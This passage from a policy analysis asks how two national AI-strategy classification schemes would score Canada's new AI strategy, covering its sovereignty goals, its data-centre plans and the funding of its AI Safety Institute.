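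Kung's scoring would be stricter. Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, called the document "light on timelines and details". The funded programmes for business would probably score 4 or 5, but a promise to introduce privacy legislation might score only 2 or 3. Canada would leave the research-focused cluster either way, but the scores given to its promises would determine which of the two broad clusters it joined.

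Neither scheme has a good place for sovereignty, which in the strategy means reducing Canada's dependence on foreign technology. The government wants data centres under Canadian control and is still finalising partnerships with a proposed capacity of 850 megawatts by 2030. It also plans to expand an alliance with Germany to share AI models and infrastructure. A 2018-style table could list the data centres under digital infrastructure, but it would not show why the government wants them, and it would omit the alliance.

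AI safety has the same problem. In Dutton's scheme, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models and studies their risks, would most naturally go under ethical AI standards, where a reader could not tell it apart from a product label. The government is giving the institute C$50 million. Manjengwa (2026), in *Six key takeaways from Canada's AI strategy*, called this far too little, at roughly 2% of the package and less than a third of what Britain spent to launch its own institute. Manjengwa works at Mila, which the strategy also funds, but the comparison is easy to check.
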